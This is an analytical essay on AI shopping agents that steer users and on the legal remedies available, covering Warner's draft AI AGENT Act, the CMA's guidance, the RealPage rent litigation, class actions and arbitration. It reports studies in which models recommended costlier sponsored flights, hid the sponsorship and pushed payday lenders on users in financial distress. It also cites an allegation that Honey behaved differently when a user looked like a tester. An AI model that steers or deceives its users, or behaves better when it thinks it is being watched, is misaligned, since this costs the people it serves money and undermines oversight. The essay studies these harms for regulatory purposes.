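In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), from Princeton and the University of Washington, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. They gave each model a system prompt, the instructions that a company gives a model before a conversation begins and that users normally don't see. In it, they told the model that the site had deals with certain airlines and suggested favouring them, but left the decision to the model. A user then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much and was otherwise no better.

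Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. (Their developers have since released newer models.) On average, models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time when the request suggested a well-off user and 49% when it suggested a poorer one.

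A traveller would have had trouble noticing the sponsorship. The models rarely lied about the flights, but when they suggested a sponsored alternative to a flight the user had already chosen, they often did not disclose the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 omitted it 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average.

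They also varied the site's commission and the user's wealth in tests of one model, GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. An investigator who looked for steering only where commissions were high could miss much of it.

Neither study measured how often companies give such instructions to agents that real people use. The experiments show only that a few lines of text would often be enough for a company to steer its users.

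### An agent that trusts the top of the list

An agent can also steer its principal without any hint from its provider. In one benchmark of shopping agents, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the page 77% of the time. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated what happens when shops and sellers learn to exploit this tendency.

The simulated market has one platform, six sellers and one AI agent that buys for consumers. In each round, the platform decides how far its ranking depends on quality and how far on payments from sellers. The sellers decide how much to pay and how aggressively to write their product descriptions. The agent then gives each product a score:

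score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses

The bonuses represent the agent's biases. The product ranked first gets a bonus of 1.30, while the best product scores only about 0.05 higher than the worst on quality and price combined. The agent picks at random, with better odds for higher scores, so it is about 3.7 times as likely to buy the first product on the list as an identical one in the middle.

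The platform and the sellers learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, and Affonso ran the simulation 100 times. Consumer surplus (quality minus price) averaged 0.303 when the platform ranked by quality and sellers described their products honestly. It fell 37%, to 0.191, after both sides had learned what was profitable, without communicating. The loss was 27% when only the platform learned. Consumers gained about 10% when only the sellers learned, because the better sellers earned more per sale and could afford more promotion.

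The 37% probably doesn't apply to real shopping. This agent gives so little weight to quality and price that it relies on the platform's ranking for nearly all its good choices. If the bonuses were removed and those weights stayed the same, it would choose almost at random, and consumer surplus would be about 0.14, less than with the exploited agent. The simulation better supports the narrower claim that an agent that relies on a shop's ranking will buy badly once the shop starts selling the top places.

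### Checking some of the purchases

When consumers in a version of the simulation overrode half of the agent's recommendations, the loss fell from 37.1% to 15.1%. This removed about 59% of the harm, but the consumers had to do half the shopping themselves. If the benefit is proportional to the effort, overriding 10% of recommendations removes about 12% of the harm, and overriding 20% removes about 24%.

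Real users also have to recognise a bad purchase when they check it. Suppose an agent makes 200 purchases a year and steers one in 20, and its user checks one in ten. The user has a 64% chance of checking at least one steered purchase. But one overpayment of $4 among the 20 purchases checked looks like ordinary bad luck.

Taping a small sample of calls was probably enough to worry a Nasdaq trader, because a recording of one bad call could reach the Department of Justice. A shopper who finds one bad purchase can return the item or change agents, but neither changes the shopper's other purchases or anyone else's.

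### What the draft requires

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft of the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer (AI AGENT) Act for comment on 29 June 2026. He introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The official entry, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists no other sponsor. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the introduced bill has the same main parts as the draft, including the duties on agents, registration and certification.

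The June text, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers agents that people authorise to deal with large online platforms on their behalf. A platform is large if it has had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. These platforms, which may offer shopping, social media, personal finance or AI, would have to give registered agents access. The bill would not cover an agent that bought only from small shops. It might not cover an agent that works through the user's own browser either, since Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address this design.

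The provider of an agent would have to register with the FTC before the agent used a platform's interface, even if the provider ran the agent only for themselves, as Bird did with the fitness classes. The FTC could accept a provider's own statement that it complies. The FTC or a private certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, so an agent could apparently steer people for six months before anyone examined it.

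The draft forbids an agent to manage a user's affairs in any way that:

- benefits the agent to the user's detriment,
- causes the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or
- conflicts with the user's directions or reasonable expectations.

The agent must also act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and must not use the user's data for advertising. It must keep real-time records of what it does for the user and provide them on request.

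Users cannot waive any of these duties, so a provider could not use its terms of service to get permission to steer them. Disclosing a commission would not satisfy the duties if the user still ended up worse off. The British rules on car loans are weaker in this respect because they compensate borrowers for undisclosed arrangements.

The first prohibition has a gap because it covers benefits to the agent, which is software, while a commission goes to the company that runs it. A court would probably read the clause to include the company, and the other two prohibitions should cover most steering anyway, but Congress could easily fix the wording.

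Private certifiers would do much of the inspecting. The FTC could recognise organisations that publish standards and periodically assess agents against them. The law would presume that a certified agent complies with its duties unless someone proves otherwise. No single platform or agent provider may own a certifier or supply most of its revenue, but a certifier could still get all its income from the companies it inspects.

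If Honey behaved better when a user looked like a tester, as the creators allege, a certifier might have approved it, and PayPal could then have gone to court with a legal presumption in its favour.

### One steered purchase

Suppose that a shopper asks a registered agent to find a particular coffee grinder at the best price. It finds one at $50 and one at $54 on a large platform, and buys the second because its system prompt favours a seller that pays the provider a commission. What the shopper could learn from the record depends on what the law counts as an action:

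| What the record contains | What the shopper could learn |
|---|---|
| The purchase | The grinder cost $54, as on the receipt |
| The purchase and every offer the agent found | The agent passed over the same grinder at $50 |
| All of these, plus the commission on each offer | The provider earned more from the $54 offer |

The draft doesn't define "actions", and a provider would have good reason to prefer the first version. The FTC could require more in the regulations it would have to write within a year. It would probably need to mention commissions explicitly, because a commission is a term in the provider's contract with the seller, not an action by the agent.

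The shopper has to ask for the record, and few people will do that for a small purchase. The draft doesn't require providers to routinely send records to anyone else, though the FTC must regularly assess whether agents comply. It also sets no minimum time for keeping records, and users may tell the agent to delete them, so a provider that wanted to hide misconduct could make deletion very easy.

A monitoring agent is more likely to read the records. The draft lets a user appoint several agents, so one could fetch another's records and look for cheaper offers that the other had passed over. It could also report what it found, because the draft allows agents, as well as users and large platforms, to file complaints with the FTC. This clause has attracted little comment, but it would give software a formal way to report a harm that no human had noticed. The seller of the $50 grinder lost a sale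 and may be angrier than the shopper, but the draft gives it no right to file a complaint unless it is a large platform.

Only the FTC could enforce the duties. The draft doesn't give the shopper a right to sue. This was probably deliberate, because another bill in the same package gives a right to sue to people whose likeness someone has used in AI-generated child abuse material (the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) lists both bills). The draft leaves state laws in place where they don't conflict with it, so the shopper might have a claim under one of those, though only for $4.

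The FTC would not open a case over $4 either. Under the draft, an agent's violations count against its provider when they form "a pattern or practice", and nobody can see a pattern in one shopper's records. The FTC would need to receive many complaints or demand many users' records itself.

The penalties could be severe if a pattern of steering were found. The draft counts each affected user as a separate violation, and a company that knowingly breaks an FTC rule can owe more than $50,000 per violation. A court would surely set a far lower figure for a $4 overcharge. Even at $100 per user, a provider that gained $4 from each would lose money on average by steering if its chance of being caught were above 4%.

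Those penalties would go to the US Treasury. The FTC can separately ask a court to order refunds when a company breaks one of its rules, but it must do so within three years of the violation. Honey's selective compliance allegedly began seven years before MegaLag's video.

### Can anyone rely on the records?

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, likes the aim of the draft but doubts that the technology is ready for it. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) points out that nobody can yet reliably explain why an agent did what it did. A model can write out its reasoning, but that reasoning may not be what led to the choice. When several agents deal with one another, it may also be impossible to trace a bad outcome to any one of them.

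This is a serious problem for records of an agent's reasons, but less so for records of its actions, because ordinary software can log each search, offer and payment without relying on the model's explanations. The provider could falsify such a log, but that would be much riskier than steering because the platform would have its own log of the same visit.

Goodman's second objection is that an agent often has to guess what its user wants. People care about price, quality, status and ethics at once, and not always consistently. The agent that bought the $54 grinder might have inferred that the shopper would rather deal with a well-known seller. Goodman warns that a plausible mistake of this kind could be hard to distinguish from an agent favouring its own side.

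Goodman is probably right about a single purchase, but a regulator could often tell steering from mistaken guesses about people's tastes by experiment. It could give the agent the same thousand requests twice, once with the lines about sponsors in its system prompt and once without. Mistaken guesses should occur about as often both times, while steering caused by those lines should largely disappear when they are removed. The regulator would need the system prompt that was in use at the time, and the draft doesn't clearly require providers to keep it. The method would also fail if the provider had trained the preference for sponsors into the model, because there would be no lines to remove.

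Reading the agent's messages to users would be a less reliable test. Maier and colleagues used three AI models to classify the same 1,000 replies. The models classified 47%, 65% and 71% of the replies as recommending the sponsored flight, and between 5% and 34% as concealing a sponsorship. Newer models would probably agree more often, but a list of offers and prices is less open to interpretation than a paragraph of travel advice.

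Goodman also worries that the draft, especially its registration requirement, may assume more independence than the FTC now has. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. The FTC could shut an agent out of every large platform by striking it off the register, and a president feuding with an AI company might push the FTC to do that to the company's agents.

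The opposite danger is that the FTC does nothing. The duties would then go unenforced, because the draft doesn't let users or state attorneys general enforce them. Congress could let the states enforce them too, as it did with the federal law on children's online privacy.

Goodman doesn't think the missing technology is fatal, because Congress can push companies and researchers to develop it. The draft starts to do this with a request for the federal standards institute, NIST, to find or write standards for auditable records.

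### Britain relies on the law it has

In March 2026 the CMA, Britain's competition and consumer regulator, published a research paper on shopping agents and other AI agents. *Agentic AI and consumers* acknowledges the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant", and notes that personalised steering could be harder for consumers to see. But unlike the draft Act, the CMA did not propose a new duty of loyalty. It relies on existing consumer law, under which businesses are responsible for their agents even if another company built them.

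The CMA's guidance includes an example similar to the coffee grinder case, in which a company offers an agent that finds the cheapest deal for each customer. Under the guidance, the company should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. A provider that favoured the $54 seller and hid the commission would probably break the law, without anyone having to decide whether software can be disloyal.

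The CMA can also act faster than the FTC could under Warner's bill. Since April 2025 it has been able to rule that a company has broken consumer law and fine it without going to court, whereas the FTC has to ask a court for penalties. British law has no threshold of 50 million customers, doesn't depend on how the agent connects to a shop, and doesn't presume that certified companies comply.

Under the guidance, each company should monitor its own agent by having an experienced person regularly review the agent's answers and any complaints. This should work for mistakes, which most companies would rather fix. It is a weak check on deliberate steering, because the company already knows what its agent is doing and customers who haven't noticed the steering don't complain.

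The CMA can demand documents once it opens an investigation, but it first needs some reason to suspect the company. Users are unlikely to provide one, because the guidance gives them no right to see what their agent did. Britain had a similar problem with car loans, where borrowers often didn't get the disclosure the rules required.

### The case against new duties

One objection to Warner's bill is that users can already protect themselves with little effort. Maier and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, asking for a neutral table of every flight and then the cheapest acceptable one. The rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% for the ten open-weight models, and the two OpenAI models made none in 200 trials. An instruction from the company's side was less effective. When the system prompt told GPT-4o to consider only the customer's interests, its rate fell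 from 45% to 26%. Maier and colleagues conclude that teaching people to ask such questions is the strongest remedy they measured, and expect price-comparison services to limit the remaining harm.

The result is impressive, but the test was easy. The sentence told the model to pick the cheapest flight, which doesn't help someone choosing a hotel or a doctor. The model was also given both flights from the start. An agent that does its own searching could leave the cheap flight out of the table, and the user would be comparing the wrong options. People who delegate their shopping entirely may never see a table.

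Maier and colleagues accept that some people would need other protection. In another of their tests, the user described financial distress and the assistant's sponsors were payday lenders. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials.

A second objection is that users might have to pay for their agents. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to strain services funded by advertising and push them towards subscriptions or flat fees. Some people would rather have a free agent that occasionally costs them $4 than pay $10 a month for a loyal one, but they could not choose the free agent because nobody can waive the duties. This is a real drawback, although, as with the weaker agents in *Project Deal*, people can choose sensibly only if they know what they are losing.

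The duties may also be too vague to comply with. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The booking might conflict with the user's reasonable expectations, even though no one paid the agent to choose that room. The bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands or exceeds an instruction. A large company can hire lawyers to deal with this uncertainty, but a small competitor might decide not to offer an agent, leaving users with fewer loyal agents to choose from.

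The loyalty duty would miss some of the harm. Affonso's agent earned nothing from its bad purchases. The platform profited by selling the top places in its ranking, and the draft Act puts no duty on platforms to rank products honestly. A user might argue that a prudent buyer would have looked further down the list, but proving this would take expert evidence about how buyers behave.

A requirement to record the offers an agent found and the commission on each would avoid most of these objections. Free agents would stay legal, and nobody would have to define loyalty or guess what a user wanted. Even Affonso's agent would leave a record of the better products it passed over. The main drawback would be the loss of privacy, since a log of everything a person's agent looked at reveals more than a list of what it bought. Providers could reduce that risk by storing the log where only the user, or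 an agent the user appoints, can open it, and by letting regulators see it only with a court order.

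## RealPage: group claims against a shared algorithm

American renters who think shared software pushed up their rents could sue without waiting for a regulator, unlike shoppers under Warner's draft. Federal antitrust law lets people who overpay because of a conspiracy sue for three times their loss, including through a class action. In October 2026 a judge in Nashville approved settlements in which landlords will pay renters about $360 million. RealPage, the Texas company that makes the software, has not settled with the renters.

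### How the software recommended rents

Landlords used to check on the competition by telephoning other buildings, and RealPage offered a faster way. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) describes it from the point of view of the states suing the company. Property managers gave RealPage private data on their upcoming vacancies, rents and discounts. RealPage used the data to recommend rents, and it allegedly had several ways of getting managers to accept its recommendations automatically.

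Suppose a building has ten empty apartments. The building across the street advertises similar ones at $2,000, so the manager would normally drop the rent to $1,900 to fill them quickly. But software with access to the other building's records might show that it is nearly full and is renewing leases at $2,050. The manager then has less reason to lower the rent. If the manager across the street gets the same kind of advice, neither manager undercuts the other, even though they have never spoken.

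A renter who viewed both buildings would find similar rents and take them for the going rate. As on Nasdaq, comparing rents with the neighbours wouldn't have helped, because they were paying an inflated price too.

RealPage denies wrongdoing. Landlords "always have 100% discretion" to reject a recommendation, according to a statement quoted in Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), and recommendations can go down as well as up. Fortune (2025) quotes the company's lawyer as saying that the private data led to lower rents, because the rents in it are typically lower than advertised ones. That may be true of landlords who would otherwise have copied advertised rents, but the complaint is that landlords without the data would have undercut each other more.

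In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing software cost affected renters an average of $70 a month each, and $3.8 billion in total in 2023. Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been without the software.

### From a news story to $360 million

A ProPublica investigation made the practice widely known in October 2022, and the first renters sued within days. By early 2023 lawyers had filed a string of class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, as Strupp (2026) recounts in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The judge let the main case go ahead at the end of 2023 but dismissed a separate one by student renters, who had not made a plausible case that anyone broke antitrust law, according to Law360's *IN RE*, a running list of rulings.

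Governments sued as well. The main results so far are:

| Who sued | Whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renters | 41 landlords and managers | $359.9 million |
| Renters | RealPage and the remaining landlords | Case continues |
| Justice Department | RealPage | No payment, but limits on data and a monitor |
| Nine states | Greystar and LivCor, two landlords | $7 million from each |
| States | RealPage | Case continues |
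| District of Columbia | Two landlords | $9.3 million |

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 after investigating for nearly two years, according to Bisnow. The settlement bars RealPage from using competing landlords' current data in its recommendations. The software can still use data that is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for up to seven years, but RealPage pays no fine and admits no wrongdoing, as Baker McKenzie (2025) explains. A judge approved the settlement in May, Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage says that in 2024 its software stopped using one customer's private data to price another's apartments.

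RealPage then argued that the federal deal left the states with nothing to sue over, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Around the start of October, the court refused to dismiss the states' case. The District of Columbia is also still suing, but a judge there has cancelled the trial planned for March 2027. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* describes this as a delay.

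Robins Kaplan, which represents the renters, reports 37 approved settlements on its *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action* page. Greystar, the country's largest landlord, agreed to pay $50 million, according to Rico (2025). The settlements total less than a tenth of what the White House economists estimated renters lost in 2023 alone, though RealPage and several other large landlords may still have to pay.

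The settlements cover people who rented in an affected building between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025. The starting date is four years before the first lawsuit, the usual time limit for antitrust claims, so anyone who overpaid only before then gets nothing. Renters have to claim by 29 January 2027. Those who do nothing get no money and still lose the right to sue the landlords that settled, according to Angeion Group's official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

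The private deals also limit what governments can recover. In July the Nashville judge ruled that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia could seek fines and court orders but not damages for their residents, because the renters' settlements had already resolved those residents' claims (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).

### Why nobody would sue alone

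A renter who lost $70 a month would lose $840 a year, which is too little to pay for proving a conspiracy among landlords. The renters' side of the case has involved more than 24 terabytes of data and nearly 15 million documents from the defendants, according to CRE Daily's *Rent-Fixing Claims Drive Massive Settlements In RealPage Case*.

Even a large claim can be a negative-value claim, because each side in a US lawsuit usually pays its own costs. Someone who spends $200,000 on proof and wins $100,000 ends up $100,000 poorer. Claims about AI are likely to be expensive to prove, because experts may have to test how a system makes its decisions while its maker fights to keep the design secret.

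### What a judge asks before certifying a class

People with similar complaints can pursue damages as a class in a US federal court only if a judge certifies the class. The judge will do so only if the questions the members have in common outweigh those that differ from person to person. A question is common if a single answer settles it for everybody. The judge also considers whether a class action is better than the alternatives and whether the people leading it will represent the rest fairly.

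Whether landlords used RealPage's software to coordinate rents is a common question, because the same emails and contracts will answer it for a renter in Phoenix and a renter in Boston. How much extra each renter paid is an individual question, but economists may be able to estimate it for everyone with one statistical model, and judges often certify a class even when its members are owed different amounts.

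RealPage's point about discretion matters here too, because if each manager decided whether to follow each recommendation, the case would involve a huge number of separate decisions. The renters reply that the recommendations were closer to orders, and that RealPage policed them.

October's approval leaves that argument unresolved. The judge certified a class for settlement, which doesn't require deciding whether a trial would be manageable. Landlords who had agreed to pay had no reason to object, but the defendants still fighting the case do.

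In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court held that about 1.5 million women could not sue Walmart as a class over pay and promotions, because nothing connected the reasons for millions of separate decisions. Walmart had a written policy against discrimination and left most decisions to local managers in about 3,400 stores. The women's expert thought that Walmart's culture made it vulnerable to bias, but could not say whether stereotypes had affected 0.5% of the decisions or 95%.

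If Walmart had used one program to score every candidate, the women who sued it could have tested that program. A group claim is therefore easier when one system replaces many decision-makers, as RealPage's software may have done across thousands of rental offices.

AI can also make group claims harder when it replaces something that used to be the same for everyone. A bank that once gave all its customers the same leaflet might now use a chatbot that gives each of them different information. If they later claim that the bank misled them, a judge may need to read each conversation. Many AI models also generate text partly at random, so two customers who ask the same question can get different advice. The difficulty isn't entirely new, since human salespeople also vary in what they say, and a chatbot at least leaves a transcript.

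### A million shoppers and one design fault

Suppose a shopping agent has a million users. Its provider wrote code that ranks offers and gives extra points to sellers who pay a commission. In a given month, each user buys one item, anything from printer ink to a mattress.

| Question | Same answer for everyone? |
|---|---|
| Did the code favour sellers who paid commission? | Yes |
| Did the provider know? | Yes |
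| Did the provider's terms disclose it? | Yes, if everyone had the same terms |
| What did the agent tell this user about the purchase? | No |
| Did the extra points change what this user bought? | No |
| How much did this user lose? | No, though a formula may answer it |

A lawyer would build the case on the code and what the provider knew about it. A claim that the agent lied to its users would be much harder to bring for the group, because it depends on a million different messages. A claim that the agent ignored what people wanted would also be much harder, since one user may have asked for the cheapest mattress and another for the one that would arrive by Friday.

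A judge could certify a class for the common questions only and leave each member to prove their own loss later. That might work if each person lost $100,000, but no one would go to trial to recover $4.

If the provider kept a full log of the offers, an expert could remove the extra points, rank the offers again and see what each user would have bought. Software could do this for a million purchases almost as easily as for one. Each user would still need a separate answer, but the same method would produce them all.

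Judges may be wary of this. In *Dukes*, the Supreme Court rejected a plan to try a sample of the women's claims and extrapolate to the rest, which it called "Trial by Formula". It was more receptive in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), where workers at a pork plant used average times to show how long they had spent putting on protective gear. The Court reasoned that each worker could have used the same averages in an individual suit. Re-ranking the offers ought to pass that test, because it is also the best evidence a single user could have.

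### When only the total is known

Suppose the agent chooses partly at random, so that ranking the offers again gives a different answer each time. Tests show that about 350,000 of the million users would have bought from a seller who paid commission without the extra points, but 500,000 did with them. The provider therefore steered about 150,000 people, at a cost of $4 each, or $600,000 in all.

Nobody can tell which 150,000 of the 500,000 were harmed, so each has a 30% chance of having been harmed. A civil claim normally requires proof that the harm was more likely than not, so all 500,000 would lose if they sued one by one, even though the provider certainly took $600,000 in total from the 150,000.

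A court could order the provider to pay the $600,000, split among the 500,000 people at $1.20 each. The people it steered would get less than they lost and the others would get a small windfall, but the provider would pay for exactly the harm it did. Legal scholars have long proposed dividing damages this way when a chemical made a cancer more common and nobody can say whose cancer it caused, but American courts have mostly declined to do so. In federal court, *TransUnion* is a further obstacle, because 350,000 of the recipients would have suffered no injury.

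A regulator would get this kind of evidence by testing an agent with and without its instructions about sponsors. The regulator could estimate how many people the agent had steered but could not identify them.

In other cases, no individual has lost anything a court could measure, even with perfect records. Suppose the provider unlawfully used its customers' shopping histories to train a pricing tool, which it sold to shops. The tool could not exist without those histories, but it would work just as well if any one person's were removed, so no customer can claim a share of the profit. The law has no settled way to give a group a claim that none of its members has, and legislators would probably have to create one.

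### Making group claims easier

Legislators could make the developer of an AI system liable for harm done through the businesses that use it. If 200 shops ran agents on the same model, each with its own instructions, customers could then focus their case against the developer on one design instead of suing the shops over 200 different set-ups.

The drawback is that the developer may have had little control over what the shops did. In the flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues, the hint to favour sponsors came from the company deploying the model. If developers had to pay damages for such hints, they might stop letting others adapt their models, and the shop that wrote the hint might pay little. Still, models differed widely in how readily they followed the hint, so developers evidently have some influence over whether it works.

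The other option is to require less proof of causation. A law could presume that a biased system harmed everyone who got a bad result from it, or could make it illegal to use the system at all. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant argued that a video interview scored by AI was a lie-detector test, which Massachusetts employers may not require. On that theory, CVS would be liable to everyone who took the test, and no applicant would have to prove that the test was why they weren't hired.

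This makes a class much easier to certify, but it can make a company pay far more than the harm it caused. In the example of the million shoppers, a rule that paid $4 to everyone who bought from a favoured seller would cost the provider $2 million, more than three times what it took.

### Agents that hide their principals

Landlords keep leases with tenants' names on them, so it is possible to work out who may be owed money in the RealPage settlements. Shops might have no such record of people who buy through shopping agents. *Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes an agent that buys through its own account, pays with a single-use card and has the parcel sent to a locker, so the shop never learns who the customer is.

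They see this as both good and bad for civil rights. A shop that can't tell its customers apart can't charge black customers more or steer women towards worse products. But victims of any discrimination that did occur would have trouble proving it. US plaintiffs usually rely on a document that reveals bias, someone from another group who was treated better, or statistics about the seller's customers. Anonymous sales produce none of these, so a judge would dismiss the case for lack of specific facts before the victim could demand the shop's records.

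If an agent completely hides who its buyer is, the missing evidence hardly matters, because there is little discrimination to prove. But Mukherjee and Chang concede that a delivery address or device details might reveal who the buyer is. A shop could charge more for parcels sent to lockers in a mostly black neighbourhood, and its records would contain only locker numbers. Mukherjee and Chang also expect discrimination to concentrate on people who can't afford a good agent.

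Mukherjee and Chang go too far when they argue that nobody could assemble the statistics. Customers know their own race and what they paid, and their agents can keep the receipts. Volunteers in the Instacart study gave researchers this kind of information, and pooled records from agents could provide it too. An agent's provider would normally know who the agent's principals were. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that providers might have to keep an audit trail that only a judge could open. That trail would also help a court find the members of a class.

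### The case against private lawsuits

In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, Goldberg and Hansen argue that states should leave the enforcement of new AI laws to government lawyers. Both work at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a firm known for defending companies. They object to laws that let private lawyers collect penalties when nobody has been hurt, but not to people suing over real losses under existing law.

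Their main example is an Illinois law on biometric data such as fingerprints. It allows people to claim $1,000 per violation, and in 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that they needn't show harm beyond the violation. Lawyers brought nine cases in the year before the ruling and 134 in the year after. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose employees scanned their fingerprints at work, could have owed $17 billion to about 9,500 workers.

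That is an absurd sum that came from counting every scan as a separate violation. Illinois changed the law in 2024 so that repeated scans of the same person count once. At $1,000 per worker, the bill would have been $9.5 million. The fault lay in how the law counted violations, since a state attorney general using the old formula could also have demanded a ruinous penalty.

Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study in which the average payment to a claimant under the Illinois law was $506, while lawyers received $11.5 million. This comparison exaggerates the lawyers' share, because it sets one person's payment against the fees for a whole group. If 45,000 people received $506 each, they would share about $23 million, and the lawyers' $11.5 million would be about a third of the combined payments and fees, which is a large share but not an unusual one.

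Their argument about the pressure to settle is stronger. In an antitrust conspiracy, a single landlord that loses at trial can owe three times the loss caused by the entire group. On the White House estimate, that would be $11.4 billion for 2023 alone. A landlord with a good defence might sensibly pay $50 million to avoid the risk, so the settlements are weak evidence of who broke the law. But the judge dismissed the student renters' case early, which suggests that weak claims don't always reach a settlement.

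Goldberg and Hansen also complain that lawyers look for violations and then recruit a few clients, while most members of the class don't know that anything happened to them. This wastes everyone's time when the violation is trivial, as when Subway was sued because some of its foot-long sandwiches measured 11½ inches. But people who don't know they have lost money need someone to look for violations on their behalf. Goldberg and Hansen would give that job to attorneys general, who tend to investigate before they sue and can give a company the chance to fix an honest mistake.

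In the RealPage cases, public lawyers did well at restricting the software and private lawyers at recovering money. The Justice Department obtained detailed limits on the software and a monitor to enforce them, but no money from the company. The state and District of Columbia settlements in the table total about $23 million, compared with $360 million for the renters. To discourage frivolous suits, California has since 2004 let people sue under its unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. A similar rule seems a reasonable compromise for AI agents, since a shopper whose agent overpaid by $4 could still sue.

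## The Concepcion ruling: contract terms that bar group claims

The renters could sue RealPage and their landlords as a group. Many people who use AI agents have agreed to terms that rule this out, usually without reading them. An arbitration clause is a contract term that sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. Companies often add a class waiver, in which the customer promises not to join any group claim. American companies can rely on these terms largely because of the Concepcion ruling, which arose from a dispute over $30.22.

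### Sales tax on a free phone

Vincent and Liza Concepcion signed up for mobile phone service in 2002. The company, later part of AT&T, advertised free phones but charged the couple $30.22 in sales tax on the phones' retail value. They sued in 2006, and their case became part of a class action for false advertising.

AT&T's contract required customers to bring claims individually, in arbitration or small claims court. California's courts often refused to enforce such terms under a rule named after a 2005 case, *Discover Bank*. The rule applied to take-it-or-leave-it consumer contracts when the sums in dispute were likely to be small and customers accused the company of deliberately cheating large numbers of people. Two lower federal courts followed it and sided with the Concepcions.

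In *AT&T Mobility LLC v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by 5 votes to 4. It held that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which makes arbitration agreements enforceable, overrides the California rule.

Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that arbitration is meant to be quick and informal, and that class arbitration is neither. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers arbitrations, had opened 283 class cases by September 2009, and none had reached a final award on the merits. Those that had closed took a median of 583 days, while an ordinary consumer case took about six months. He added that an arbitrator would need formal procedures to bind people who took no part. He also argued that a company could lose an enormous sum with almost no right of appeal, which would push it to settle doubtful claims.

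Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, thought the arbitration terms in AT&T's contract gave the Concepcions a good deal. AT&T had to pay the arbitration costs of any claim that wasn't frivolous. If an arbitrator awarded a customer more than AT&T's last offer, the customer got at least $7,500 and double their lawyer's fees.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, pointed out that AT&T could avoid paying the $7,500 by refunding the $30.22, and asked what rational lawyer would take the case for a share of that. He quoted an appeals court's earlier remark that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". California's rule treated waivers the same way in court and in arbitration, so Breyer thought Scalia should have compared class arbitration with a class action in court, which might well take longer.

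Scalia was probably right that AT&T's terms served people who complained, and the Concepcions could at least see the charge they disputed. But a company that refunds only the few who complain keeps nearly everything it overcharged. The trial judge had praised AT&T's terms but ruled against the company for much the same reason, finding that AT&T had not shown that individual arbitration could deter misconduct as well as class actions do.

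Regulators can still sue after the ruling, because an arbitration clause does not bind them. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court let a federal agency seek damages for a worker who had agreed to arbitrate. The federal consumer finance regulator tried to ban class waivers in many financial contracts in 2017, but Congress cancelled the ban before companies had to comply.

### Thousands of claims at once

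Companies that promised to pay arbitration costs had assumed that few people would ask for arbitration. Lawyers responded with mass arbitration, filing thousands of individual cases at once, each with a fee the company must pay.

In *Abernathy v. DoorDash* (2020), 5,010 couriers who said the delivery company had wrongly treated them as contractors asked a federal court to make it arbitrate, as its own contract required. The AAA's fee for DoorDash was $1,900 a case:

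5,010 × $1,900 = $9,519,000

DoorDash owed this before any arbitrator had considered a claim. It refused to pay and hoped to resolve the claims through a class settlement, a group procedure that its contract denied to the couriers. Judge William Alsup wrote that "this hypocrisy will not be blessed" and ordered DoorDash to arbitrate.

Fees on this scale can deter even very small overcharges. If a company steers a million users into overpaying by $4 each, the fees for about 2,100 claimants, or one victim in 475, would wipe out its $4 million gain. The effect is similar to multiplying damages, except that the money goes to the arbitration provider. Victims who never sign up with a law firm get nothing, whereas a class action would normally include them automatically.

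Companies can fairly object that they pay the same fee for a bad claim as for a good one. The AAA has since reduced what companies must pay upfront in mass cases.

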